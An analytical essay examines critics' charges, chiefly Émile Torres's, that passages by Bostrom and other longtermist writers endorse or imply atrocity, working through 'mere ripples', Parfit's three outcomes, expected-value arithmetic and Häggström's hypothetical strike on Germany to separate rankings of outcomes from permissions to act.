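# Disputed passages in longtermist and AI risk writing, and whether they endorse harmful means

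## The writers, the disputed passages and the three charges made against them

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, but the ideas are older and owe much to papers that Nick Bostrom, also an Oxford philosopher, published from the early 2000s on. Since 2021, critics have quoted a handful of passages by Bostrom and a few other writers as evidence that longtermism would excuse atrocity. The best known of these critics, Émile P. Torres, used to defend longtermism. Defenders answer that Torres quotes the passages out of context, or that the passages only compare how bad different outcomes would be and don't justify any action.

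### The ideas behind the passages

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, sets out three premises of longtermism in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*: future people have moral worth, there could be very many of them, and what we do today can affect how well their lives go. Someone who pays for pandemic defences partly for the sake of people born in the year 2500 is acting on longtermism. Strong longtermism is the bolder thesis that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend it in *The case for strong longtermism*, where they take the far future to start roughly a century from now.

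An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if no one died while its rulers set it up, because the loss would be permanent. A war that killed a billion people would not be one, so long as the survivors could rebuild.

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, so on this measure it beats saving five people for certain. An outcome that involves enough lives can dominate the sum even if its probability is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives (100 trillion) if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and 10³⁶ if biological humans fill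 the Milky Way. Even at a probability of one in 10,000, the Milky Way scenario adds 10³² lives to the expected total, which is 10¹⁸ times the Earthbound figure. For comparison, they estimate that $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 of a life in the near term.

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. On this view, a person should break a promise to a dead friend if somebody gains and nobody loses. Total utilitarianism is the consequentialist view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist. By that standard, a world of ten billion happy people is better than one of five billion equally happy people, even though nobody in the smaller world is missing anything.

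A side constraint is a moral limit on what we may do to people, and it holds even when breaking it would bring about more good. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. If there is a side constraint against killing, the surgeon must let the five die. Someone can consistently agree that five deaths are a worse outcome than one and still forbid the killing, but that position is not consequentialist.

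The difference between how good an outcome is and what anyone may do to reach it matters throughout the dispute. Greaves and MacAskill separate an axiological version of their thesis, about the value of our options, from a deontic one, about what we ought to do, and argue for each separately. They temporarily assume total utilitarianism's way of adding up value, which they call controversial, and then argue that the case survives several ways of relaxing that assumption. In *A Harmful Idea*, the rejoinder to Balwit, Torres still holds that the argument rests largely on utilitarian reasoning in practice, and that a contractualist (for whom morality rests on principles that people could justify to one another) would have no reason to mourn lives that never begin. These views can both be right, since an argument can have several possible foundations even if most of its readers rely on one of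 them.

### The writers and their critic

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. He and MacAskill founded effective altruism. Crary (2023) describes it in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* as a philanthropic programme, inspired by utilitarianism, that claims to guide donors to the most good per unit of money or time. Hilary Greaves is an Oxford philosopher and MacAskill's co-author. Nick Beckstead wrote his 2013 doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future, and later oversaw large grants to Bostrom's institute.

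Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, comes from outside academic philosophy. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and became known for his online essays. The disputed texts are therefore of quite different kinds, and a thesis chapter that explores an argument does not commit its writer in the same way as a remark on social media.

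Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who has written four books, most recently a history of ideas about human extinction, according to The Nation's author page, *Émile Torres* (2026). They were an insider from 2009 to 2019, by the dates they give in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026). In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they recall being a "true believer" who gave talks at the Future of Humanity Institute and published dozens of articles defending longtermism. By the end of 2019 they thought it was bad philosophy that people could use, if they took it literally, to "justify" a wide range of extreme actions. Torres uses "they" but signed the early critiques "Phil Torres", so replies from 2021 say "he".

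### The dispute since 2021

Torres started the public argument in early 2021 with a self-published mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, and announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Readers there had trouble identifying its target, and one was unsure whether it was longtermism, Bostrom's views, utilitarianism or consequentialism in general. Torres answered that the target was "Bostromism", a combination of total utilitarianism and transhumanism (the project of transforming human beings through technology).

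In March 2021 Haydn Belfield replied with *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. Belfield conceded more than later defenders did. He wrote that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill had since rebuilt the position without the assumptions that caused the problems. He described the claim that longtermists would have to accept mass murder to prevent extinction as a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, with classic answers.

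Torres then took the case to general readers. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) appeared in the magazine Current Affairs in July and brought together most of the passages that people still argue about. A longer essay followed in Aeon in October. Balwit responded to both, though mainly to the Aeon essay, and objected chiefly to selective quotation. Torres replied by reprinting Balwit's text with comments between the paragraphs. By then the exchange had turned personal, and both sides were making accusations of bad faith.

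Crary, a moral philosopher, added a second academic critique in 2023. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements from transhumanism to longtermism. Torres explains in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the term began as shorthand for an unwieldy list. Ozy Brennan attacked the idea in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*.

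The disputed passages are old, but the latest round of the dispute is from 2026, and Torres is still expanding the criticism based on them. In March the philosopher David Thorstad published *Getting it right (Part 4: Criticism)*, part of a series on what effective altruists do admirably, and linked to Belfield's reply from five years earlier. In September Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the movement "a dangerous cult" and warned that the AI company's expected stock-market listing would bring it billions of dollars. The essay opens with people's conduct, starting with that of the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, rather than with quotations from philosophers. In November Torres objected to news outlets giving Bostrom and others a platform. A week later, Torres said in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*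 (2026) that they were founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute".

### The passages

Most of the quotations come from Bostrom, and most of those predate the word "longtermism".

- Bostrom calls the worst disasters in history "mere ripples" in the larger story of life.
- Bostrom describes a collapse of civilization from which humanity could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".
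- Bostrom warns against spending scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" when it could go towards reducing existential risk.
- Bostrom calculates that a minute reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill make a more modest calculation of the same type, with a million lives.
- Beckstead writes that saving a life in a rich country now seems to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.
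- Bostrom discusses preemptive attack and, in a later paper, mass surveillance as ways to avert catastrophe.
- Yudkowsky argues for preferring the torture of one person to tiny harms spread over an immense number of people, and has made later remarks about how much death or destruction would be worth accepting to prevent a disaster with AI.

### Endorsement, implication and influence

People who quote these passages make three different charges against the writers or their ideas, often in the same paragraph. The charge of endorsement is that the writer approves of a harmful act. The charge of implication is that the doctrine in the passage, applied consistently, permits or requires a harmful act, whatever the writer thinks. The charge of influence is that people who accept the doctrine will be more likely to do or excuse harm, whether or not it logically permits or requires harm.

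A sentence can imply something far from what its writer endorses. Suppose a retired teacher writes in a leaflet raising money for malaria nets, "The right act is always the one that leaves the most wellbeing in the world." The teacher has never wished anyone dead and is thinking about preventing malaria. No fair reader could find approval of killing in the leaflet, so the charge of endorsement fails.

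Suppose the surgeon with five dying patients and one healthy visitor could kill the visitor without anyone ever finding out. If doing so leaves the most wellbeing in the world, the teacher's sentence implies that it is the right act. The teacher may be horrified by that result, but the charge is about what the sentence implies, and it stands until the teacher answers it. The teacher can withdraw the word "always", add a side constraint, or try to show that such killings would never really leave the world better off (secrets get out, and people would stop going to hospital).

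A slightly different sentence, "A world with more wellbeing is better than a world with less," compares worlds but leaves open what anyone may do to bring about the better one. A critic can conclude from it that the visitor may be killed only by adding the premise that we may always do whatever brings about the better world. Much of the argument over the real passages is about whether the author or the critic supplied that premise.

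The charge of influence is separate because it concerns readers, who may never notice what a doctrine implies or may draw a violent conclusion that it does not support. Only evidence about what people believe and do can settle this charge. One reader of the mini-book's announcement made it specific enough to answer by asking Torres how likely they thought it was that a million or more people would die within a century in a genocide justified substantially by longtermist ideas.

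Torres has made all three charges. In the rejoinder to Balwit, Torres says that the target is the view Bostrom articulates and not Bostrom himself, which is the charge of implication, but also that Bostrom "endorses preemptive war/violence", which is the charge of endorsement. Torres made the charge of influence to the magazine Farsight, saying that "true believers" could use the ideology to justify extreme measures, including violence. But believers could use almost any doctrine that way, and the charge as defined above requires that belief make harm more likely. The mini-book's thesis, as readers quoted it, is that longtermism has all the ingredients "needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". That might mean that the doctrine really would make genocide right, which calls for a philosophical argument, or that a killer might cite it, which calls for evidence about killers.

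### How far a passage goes

It also helps to ask how much, if anything, a passage says about action. There are four steps, each with an invented line as an example.

| What the passage does | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Ranks outcomes | "The death of five people is worse than the death of one." |
| Implies a permission | "The right act is always the one that leaves the most wellbeing in the world." |
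| States a permission under conditions | "Killing one person is permissible if nothing else will save a million." |
| Recommends an act | "The police should shoot this man tonight." |

A passage that only ranks outcomes cannot support the charge of endorsement, and it supports the charge of implication only when combined with a premise about what we may do. Anyone who says harm is permissible under certain conditions approves of it in those cases, however remote, although many people who are not consequentialists would also accept the example in the table. The conditions matter a great deal, since they can be as strict as "if nothing else will save a million" or as loose as "if it might slightly help".

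The table assumes that the author is speaking in their own voice. Philosophers often describe what a theory permits in order to examine or reject the theory. An author who reports that utilitarianism permits an act is not claiming that the act is permissible unless they also adopt that conclusion.

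## Calling past disasters small by comparison with extinction

Bostrom's lines about "mere ripples" and "a small misstep" compare enormous disasters with the end of humanity. Defenders read them as claims only about comparative badness, which is how bad one thing is next to another, and not about absolute badness, which is how bad it is on its own. Similarly, a doctor who says a broken leg is a smaller injury than a broken neck doesn't think broken legs are minor. One early reader of *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* gave the simplest version of this defence, saying that some things are bigger than others and that this doesn't stop the smaller ones from being bad.

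Bostrom wrote "mere" and "small", which people also use for things that hardly matter, so we have to look at the surrounding text to see whether he meant only the comparison. The defence would be enough on its own if he had written "smaller".

### The "mere ripples" paragraph

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is one that is both global and terminal.

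In section 1.2, Bostrom warns that calling a global risk "endurable" doesn't mean it is acceptable or not very serious. His examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade. He writes that both would be "extremely horrible events" even though humanity could eventually recover, and that they could be terminal for many individuals and persecuted ethnic groups.

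A few paragraphs later, Bostrom explains why existential risks are so hard to manage. He argues that long experience of trial and error with recurring hazards has shaped our instincts and attitudes toward danger. His examples include dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, volcanic eruptions, the two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. Such events are tragic for the people immediately affected, he writes, but from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He adds that they haven't significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species.

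The paragraph is mainly about learning by trial and error, which requires survivors. A city that burns down can rebuild in brick, and other cities can copy it, but nobody can do the equivalent after extinction. The habits people formed by surviving past disasters are therefore a poor guide to extinction risks.

That argument depends on only one fact about past catastrophes, that humanity survived them, so Bostrom could have called them "survivable." "Mere ripples" is a stronger claim than the argument needs, and the sentence about total suffering is stronger still. But nothing in the paragraph concerns what anyone may do to prevent extinction, so it doesn't support the charge that Bostrom endorses harm.

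### A small misstep and a flat line on a graph

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) adapted Neil Armstrong's words on the moon to call the breakdown of global civilization "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". The passage separates extinction from catastrophes that fall short of it, such as an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States. Another of his examples is a plague that kills everyone it infects, but which some groups escape by quarantining themselves in time, so that humanity survives even if 95% of the world's people die. He writes that a comeback is impossible after extinction or another existential catastrophe. If humanity survives the collapse of its civilization, it could potentially recover, so he calls the collapse a small misstep for the species as a whole.

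Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom puts the world's population at 6.6 billion at the time of writing and about 200 million in the year 1. A plague that killed 95% of people would leave 330 million to begin a recovery, more than were alive in the year 1. It would also kill about 6.3 billion, which Bostrom calls a giant massacre in the first half of his joke.

In the next sentence Bostrom repeats that an existential catastrophe differs in kind from a "mere" collapse of civilization, this time putting "mere" in quotation marks himself. He then adds that, as far as our moral and prudential attitudes go, "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". In a note, he asks how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than an event that killed 99% of people but allowed eventual recovery, and says that the answer "requires a theory of value". In 2009, then, he ranks existential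 catastrophe as the worse of the two but doesn't say by how much.

He treats climate change in a similar way later in the paper. He cites an estimate that unchecked warming would reduce welfare by as much as a permanent fall of 5 to 20% in consumption per person, and says that in absolute terms this would be a huge harm. He then says that other influences on economic growth will completely swamp it, since world output grew by some 3,700% over the twentieth century. Torres quotes both points in the Current Affairs article and objects that this is cold comfort to people in the Maldives who will lose their homeland. The objection has some force even if the forecast is right, because growth in one place doesn't compensate people for losses in another unless somebody transfers the money.

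The same difficulty affects the population graph in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He suggests that imagining something a bit worse than the world wars, the Spanish flu or the Holocaust would not convey how bad an existential catastrophe would be, because these "horrible events" scarcely register on a graph of world population over the last century. He writes in the caption that someone who stares hard at the line can perhaps just make out a slight, temporary slowing of growth.

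Out of context, that passage looks like an attempt to measure the Holocaust by a dip in a line. But Bostrom drops that measure in the next paragraph, where he says an existential catastrophe would be especially bad because it would destroy the future, not because it would make the line plunge.

A population graph is a poor measure of atrocity, because even a huge death toll can be a small share of the population, and births offset murders in the total. Torres puts civilian deaths in the Second World War at 40 million, which was less than 2% of the people then alive. The main philosophical disagreement behind the ranking is also about whether new lives can make up for lost ones.

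### Parfit's three outcomes

Straight after the graph, Bostrom quotes the thought experiment from which the ranking descends. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit published it in 1984 and asked readers to weigh three possible futures against one another:

1. The world stays at peace.
2. Nuclear war breaks out and 99% of people die.
3. Nuclear war breaks out and everyone dies.

Peace is better than a war that kills 99% of people, and that war is better than one that kills everyone. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that most people think it is the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization's whole possible history were one day, its history so far would be a fraction of a second.

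With the 2009 population of 6.6 billion, a war that killed 99% of people would kill about 6.5 billion. Killing the remaining 1% would end another 66 million lives and prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of those future lives is about 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives of normal length, based on a billion people living at a time for a billion years. If those lives count as much as the lives of people who already exist, killing the last 1% is about a million and a half times worse than killing the first 99%.

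Bostrom's conclusion depends on assumptions that he states openly. He assumes that the value of a life doesn't depend on when it occurs or on whether the person exists yet. He says that one could relax these assumptions, and that he won't try to settle the underlying disagreement. In a passage that Torres quotes, the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer explains that, on this view, the death of an existing person is no greater loss of value than the failure to conceive a child, provided the two lives would have been equally long and good.

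Many philosophers reject this. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) quotes Jan Narveson, who said that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Someone who gives no value to merely possible people can agree with Parfit that the third outcome is the worst. But on this view, going from the second outcome to the third adds only 66 million deaths, while going from the first to the second adds 99 times as many. Most people would then be right that the first difference is greater, and Parfit would be wrong.

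Torres argues for this side with an imaginary man called Jack, who could have come into existence two decades ago but never did. Nobody mourns Jack, Torres says, and losing a best friend is a completely different matter from Jack's non-existence. Balwit gives an opposing example in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, in which everyone on Earth discovers that they are sterile. People who had wanted children would suffer, but Balwit thinks there would be some further badness, because eventually nobody would be around to listen to music or laugh at a joke. Torres denies that there would be any further badness. These cases isolate the disagreement better than Parfit's wars do, since nobody in them is killed. Neither case proves much to someone who doesn't already share the intuition, and Torres acknowledges that views which count only actual people have problems of their own.

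Rejecting the value of possible people weakens some of Bostrom's comparisons more than others. Extinction would still be far worse than the Second World War, because killing 6.6 billion people would mean about 165 times as many deaths as the civilian toll that Torres gives. But at 1/165 the size of extinction, the war is too large to be called a ripple. The metaphor makes more sense if the 10¹⁶ future lives count, since the ratio is then about one to 250 million. The "small misstep" comparison is false if only existing people matter, because a collapse that kills 99% of them would be almost as bad as extinction.

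An existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it, need not kill anyone. Torres imagines humanity giving up the most dangerous technologies and living for the rest of Earth's history in friendly green communities where everyone owns a kitten and watches the sunset. This would count as an existential catastrophe because Bostrom's 2013 paper defines "permanent stagnation" as any future in which humanity survives without reaching technological maturity. Bostrom says that stagnation is comparable in seriousness to extinction, so on his simplifying assumptions Torres's peaceful world would rank as much worse than the Second World War. Parfit's example doesn't commit anyone to that ranking, since it compares only peace and two wars. A reader can accept that the last 1% matters most and still think that a long, happy plateau is not comparable to a massacre.

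### Torres's reading and Balwit's reply

In Current Affairs, Torres concludes that longtermists "trivialize past atrocities" and give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimize comparable ones in the future. Torres goes further in *Against longtermism*, an Aeon essay from October 2021, writing that the worst disasters and atrocities in history become "almost imperceptible trivialities" from Bostrom's perspective. On that view, a climate catastrophe that cut the population by 75% for two thousand years would be like a toe that a 90-year-old man stubbed when he was two.

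Both of those descriptions are Torres's own. The stubbed toe is about right for duration, since two thousand years out of a billion correspond to roughly an hour and a half of a 90-year life. But as a measure of how bad the event would be, it conflicts with what Bostrom wrote. He called a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only ten years "extremely horrible", a description that doesn't fit a stubbed toe.

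Torres shortens the "mere ripples" sentence with an ellipsis in both articles. The missing words are "from the perspective of humankind as a whole", which the Current Affairs piece supplies just before the quotation, so the cut does little harm there. A more serious omission is that neither article's discussion of the phrase mentions the argument about trial and error or the warning in section 1.2. Torres also adds the Holocaust to Bostrom's list of disasters. Bostrom's 2002 list included the war but not the Holocaust, but he did name the Holocaust in the 2013 caption, so adding it isn't unfair to his view.

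The weakest step in Torres's argument comes after the quotation. Torres reasons that future disasters on the scale of the world wars must also count as ripples, and that if they pose no direct existential risk, "we ought not to worry much about them". This conclusion follows only if we should worry about a disaster in proportion to its share of everything at stake. Bostrom makes no such claim in the "mere ripples" paragraph or in the 2009 passage.

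Bostrom comes closer in 2013, when he proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Combined with his claim that even tiny reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value, the rule does give disasters that humanity can survive a much lower priority for scarce altruistic resources. But it doesn't make those disasters acceptable or prescribe how anyone should feel about the dead. Similarly, a doctor with time for only one of two patients may leave a broken leg untreated and still recognize that the patient is in pain.

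Balwit's reply rests on Bostrom's sentence about "unimaginably bad" outcomes, which Torres leaves out after quoting the line just before it. Balwit argues that Bostrom's view doesn't make the lesser catastrophe less important, but makes the existential one even more important. Someone who calls one event a genocide and another a murder isn't saying that murder is fine. Balwit is right about the omission and the logic of comparisons, but states Bostrom's claim a little more firmly than Bostrom did, since he wrote "perhaps".

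"Importance" can also mean a claim on people's time and money, and in that sense the comparison does make the lesser catastrophe less important. Balwit more or less grants this, writing that many longtermist researchers encourage people to work on existential risks instead of smaller-scale risks. Balwit says the advice concerns where some extra effort would do the most good, and isn't a plan for all of society's resources. That limit is reasonable, but victims of survivable disasters still have a weaker claim on longtermists' help, which is much of what worries Torres.

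Torres answers that "unimaginably bad" does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thought, whereas "existential risk" and maxipok do a great deal. Torres is right about the theory. Removing the phrase from the 2009 paper would leave its definitions and four families of scenarios unchanged. In the 2013 paper, maxipok helps in choosing which of the two outcomes to prevent, whereas calling both unimaginably bad would not.

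But the phrase can be evidence of Bostrom's attitude even if it plays no part in his theory, and to say that people "trivialize" atrocities is to accuse them of an attitude. Calling mass death unimaginably bad is some evidence that the speaker doesn't think it trivial. The point about "zero work" is relevant to Torres's declared target, which is Bostrom's view and not Bostrom himself, but it doesn't defend the claim about what longtermists feel towards the dead.

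### Whether the disasters changed the total of suffering

Balwit's defence doesn't cover one sentence in the 2002 paragraph, where Bostrom says that the worst catastrophes "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". This is a factual claim about the past, and he gives no figure or source for it. Torres could have challenged this claim, but both of the 2021 articles end the quotation just before it.

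The claim may well hold if "significantly" means "as a large share of the total" and we consider each disaster separately. If each of the 40 million civilians who died in the Second World War lost 40 years of life, the total loss was 1.6 billion years. People lived roughly 300 billion years in total during the twentieth century (an average population of three billion over a hundred years), so the loss was about half of one percent. Counting soldiers would raise the share, but it would still be small.

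Years of life are a crude measure of suffering, however. They leave out the pain of those who died and the grief of those who didn't, as well as hunger, displacement and injury among hundreds of millions of survivors. Someone who weights extreme agony far more heavily than its duration would attribute a much larger share of human suffering to these disasters, and there is no agreed method for calculating that share. The phrase "they haven't significantly affected the total" is also ambiguous, because "they" could mean each disaster or all of them together. Bostrom's list includes epidemics of influenza, smallpox and plague, along with wars and earthquakes, and together these may make up a large part of all human suffering even if each one is a small part.

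The rest of the sentence, about the long-term fate of the species, is hard to reconcile with a passage two paragraphs later. There Bostrom identifies the first detonation of an atomic bomb as the first human-made existential risk, because some people feared at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. He calls the nuclear arsenals that followed a much greater risk. The bomb came out of a wartime programme. If the Second World War produced humanity's first means of destroying itself, it's odd to list the war among events that did not greatly affect humanity's fate.

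Bostrom could answer that he wrote "determined", and that other causes might have produced the same weapons a little later. In the 2009 paper he conjectures that if research and development continue, all the important basic capabilities that technology can provide will eventually arrive. But he also says that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the society that receives them. A war can change both. This makes the sentence about totals the least secure part of the paragraph, even with more context, but it doesn't affect the argument about trial and error.

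### Whether the tone is a fair target

Balwit shows, perhaps without meaning to, that a sound ranking can be badly worded, by retelling Parfit's comparison in a different tone. In Balwit's version, the war that kills 99% of people is "a horrific tragedy involving unspeakable suffering", followed by grief, back-breaking struggle and perhaps, after thousands of years, a world full of people again. The war that kills everyone leaves a barren Earth. This is the same ranking as Bostrom's, without being flippant, so critics can object to Bostrom's pun about a moon landing without having to refute the ranking.

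The complaint about tone also has some substance. The phrase "Tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected" limits the tragedy to those people, and the passage then takes a wider view in which only totals and the survival of the species seem to count. Many people would say that the Second World War was a tragedy for humankind and not just for those it touched, perhaps because it showed what human beings were willing to do to one another, which totals don't measure.

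In a passage that Torres quotes, Singer, a utilitarian, warns that viewing current problems through the lens of longtermism and existential risk can "shrink those problems to almost nothing". Singer credits Torres with the point, so the passage isn't independent support for it, but it does show that one can share the worry without rejecting utilitarianism.

Whether Bostrom's phrasing has made readers more indifferent is a separate question. The Current Affairs article opens with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to Bostrom's institute, telling CNBC in 2020 that climate change won't be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. Torres traces the remark to longtermist philosophers, and it may show that they influenced Tallinn's vocabulary. It is weak evidence of callousness, because Tallinn was only classifying a risk, and Torres later tentatively agrees that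 climate change is unlikely to count as an existential risk on Bostrom's definition.

Torres has also used the metaphor approvingly. Beard and Torres (2020) titled their history of existential risk research *Ripples on the great sea of life*. The following year, in Current Affairs, Torres listed the metaphor among Bostrom's "incendiary remarks". Beard and Torres begin the version they published in 2024 by saying, in their own voice, that humanity now faces challenges so great that all the setbacks and tragedies of its history are "mere ripples" by comparison. They then ask how people who have known only ripples could understand tidal waves, let alone stop them.

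That is very close to Bostrom's own point about trial and error, except that it covers every tragedy in history, while he had referred to a list of them. Presumably neither author meant to belittle the Holocaust. Torres can reply that the objection was always to the theory of value behind the phrase, and that a person can fear unprecedented dangers without accepting that theory. But then the words alone don't show that whoever uses them thinks little of past atrocities. Later in the same chapter, Beard and Torres return to the phrase as part of Bostrom's outlook, which they sum up by saying that "all that really matters" are scenarios such as stagnation, irreversible collapse and extinction. Bostrom had written in 2013 that there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe.

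## Whether enormous expected value makes mass killing permissible

Judging one catastrophe to be worse than another doesn't permit anyone to cause the lesser one. Critics think that longtermism leads to such a permission all the same, because of the numbers that Bostrom attached to the comparison in 2013. Singer, in a passage that Torres quotes, writes that looking at problems in this way can provide "a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve our odds of surviving long enough to spread beyond Earth. This is a charge of implication, and it needs an argument with several steps:

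1. Extinction would cost at least 10¹⁶ future lives.
2. Even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction is therefore worth more than millions of lives.
3. We may do whatever has the greatest expected value, by any means.
4. Some atrocity would cut the probability of extinction on balance.
5. So that atrocity is permissible.

The claim that we may use any means, or the any-means premise, is what turns a ranking of outcomes into a permission. It permits only the option with the greatest expected value, so a mass killing must reduce the risk by enough to outweigh the deaths it causes and must do better than every alternative, including those that kill nobody.

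### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom supplies the claims about value himself. His cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth and that no minds run on computers. He then considers reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point". A percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 100 million. Multiplying gives

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

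That is 100 million, which Bostrom correctly describes as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

His other calculation starts from 10⁵² lives, on the assumption that most future minds will be emulations of human brains running on computers. He allows this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The product is

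10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom, however, puts the result at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The correct figure strengthens his argument, but the error shows how hard it is to grasp such large quantities intuitively.

"One might consequently argue", Bostrom writes, that the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. Torres drops the hedge and paraphrases this as the claim that minuscule reductions are the "moral equivalent" of saving billions of actual people. The paraphrase matches the expected value calculation, which does give this result if future lives count equally.

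Bostrom adds in the next sentence that saving a billion lives would almost certainly raise or lower the total existential risk, and that one might argue that this side effect would matter more than the lives themselves. If so, the same must be true of killing a billion people. On these assumptions, the victims hardly count, and nearly everything depends on whether the killing makes extinction more or less likely.

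The assumptions behind the calculations are all about value. Bostrom treats present and future lives alike and assumes that their value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He presents this as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories, to help decide which risks deserve priority. A reader can accept these assumptions and still believe that nobody may do certain things to another person.

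### The missing premise about means

Bostrom's argument doesn't include the premise that any means are permissible. The nearest thing to it is maxipok, his rule of thumb about avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls it at best a prima facie suggestion and "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are clearly other moral ends. He thinks it is useful "as an aid to prioritization" and goes on to apply it to philanthropy. Advice about which causes to fund, such as asteroid detection instead of an art museum, doesn't imply that killing for those causes is permissible.

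Still, Bostrom's caveat offers only a partial defense, because it mentions other ends but no side constraints, which would limit the means. Ends such as relieving poverty or preserving a language can be weighed against one another, and if preventing extinction is worth 10¹⁶ lives, it will outweigh almost any other end. Bostrom neither asserts nor excludes the any-means premise there.

Some readers already accept the any-means premise. Utilitarians do, and Bostrom recommends maxipok in his abstract as a "strongly action-guiding principle for utilitarian concerns". To convince them that maxipok permits mass killing, a critic only has to find an atrocity that would reduce existential risk. Balwit points out in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Bostrom is not a consequentialist. This helps answer the charge that he endorses mass killing, but not the charge that his doctrine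 implies it. Torres can press the second charge only if the doctrine itself includes the any-means premise.

In *How to neglect the long term*, the Oxford philosopher Wilkinson (2023) defines longtermism as a claim about which options are best in some of our most important decisions. It doesn't follow that we ought to choose those options, and certainly not that we ought to pursue them "by whatever means are necessary".

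Defenders can't reasonably object to testing a principle on far-fetched cases, because Bostrom does it himself when he compares maxipok with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. He argues that we can never rule out a cosmic accident that is about to destroy the Earth, so the worst case is always imminent extinction, and maximin implies that we should all start partying. He finds this implausible and prefers maxipok. Torres holds longtermism to the same standard, writing that a theory implying that we should kill babies has "gone seriously wrong" even if practical reasons always stop us from doing it.

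### A lunatic somewhere in Germany

The best-known attempt to describe an atrocity that would reduce the risk is in *Here Be Dragons* (2016), by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. He found it hard to fault Bostrom's reasoning in the abstract, but felt uneasy about what a politician might do with it. Suppose the head of the CIA tells the US president that somewhere in Germany a lunatic is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and the CIA doesn't know who or where this person is. A president who accepts Bostrom's argument and does the arithmetic may decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Ten years later, in *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström specified that he had meant Bostrom's calculation about a millionth of a percentage point.

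About 83 million people live in Germany. Assume that the strike would certainly kill all of them and stop the lunatic.

| What the sum includes | Expected lives lost without a strike | Expected lives lost with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 10 billion | 83 million |
| Only the 8 billion people now alive | 8,000 | 83 million |
| 10¹⁶ future lives, if the strike adds a risk of two in a million | 10 billion | 20 billion, plus 83 million |

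If future lives count, the lunatic threatens about 120 times as many expected lives as the strike would take. Even a police search, which needn't kill anyone, would need a more than 99% chance of success to do better than the strike. So Bostrom's values and the any-means premise do justify killing a whole country's population, provided the strike has no other effects.

If only living people count, however, the strike would kill about 10,000 times as many people as it could be expected to save. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does the same two multiplications for an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He also gets 8,000 expected deaths if only living people count and 10 billion if future people count too.

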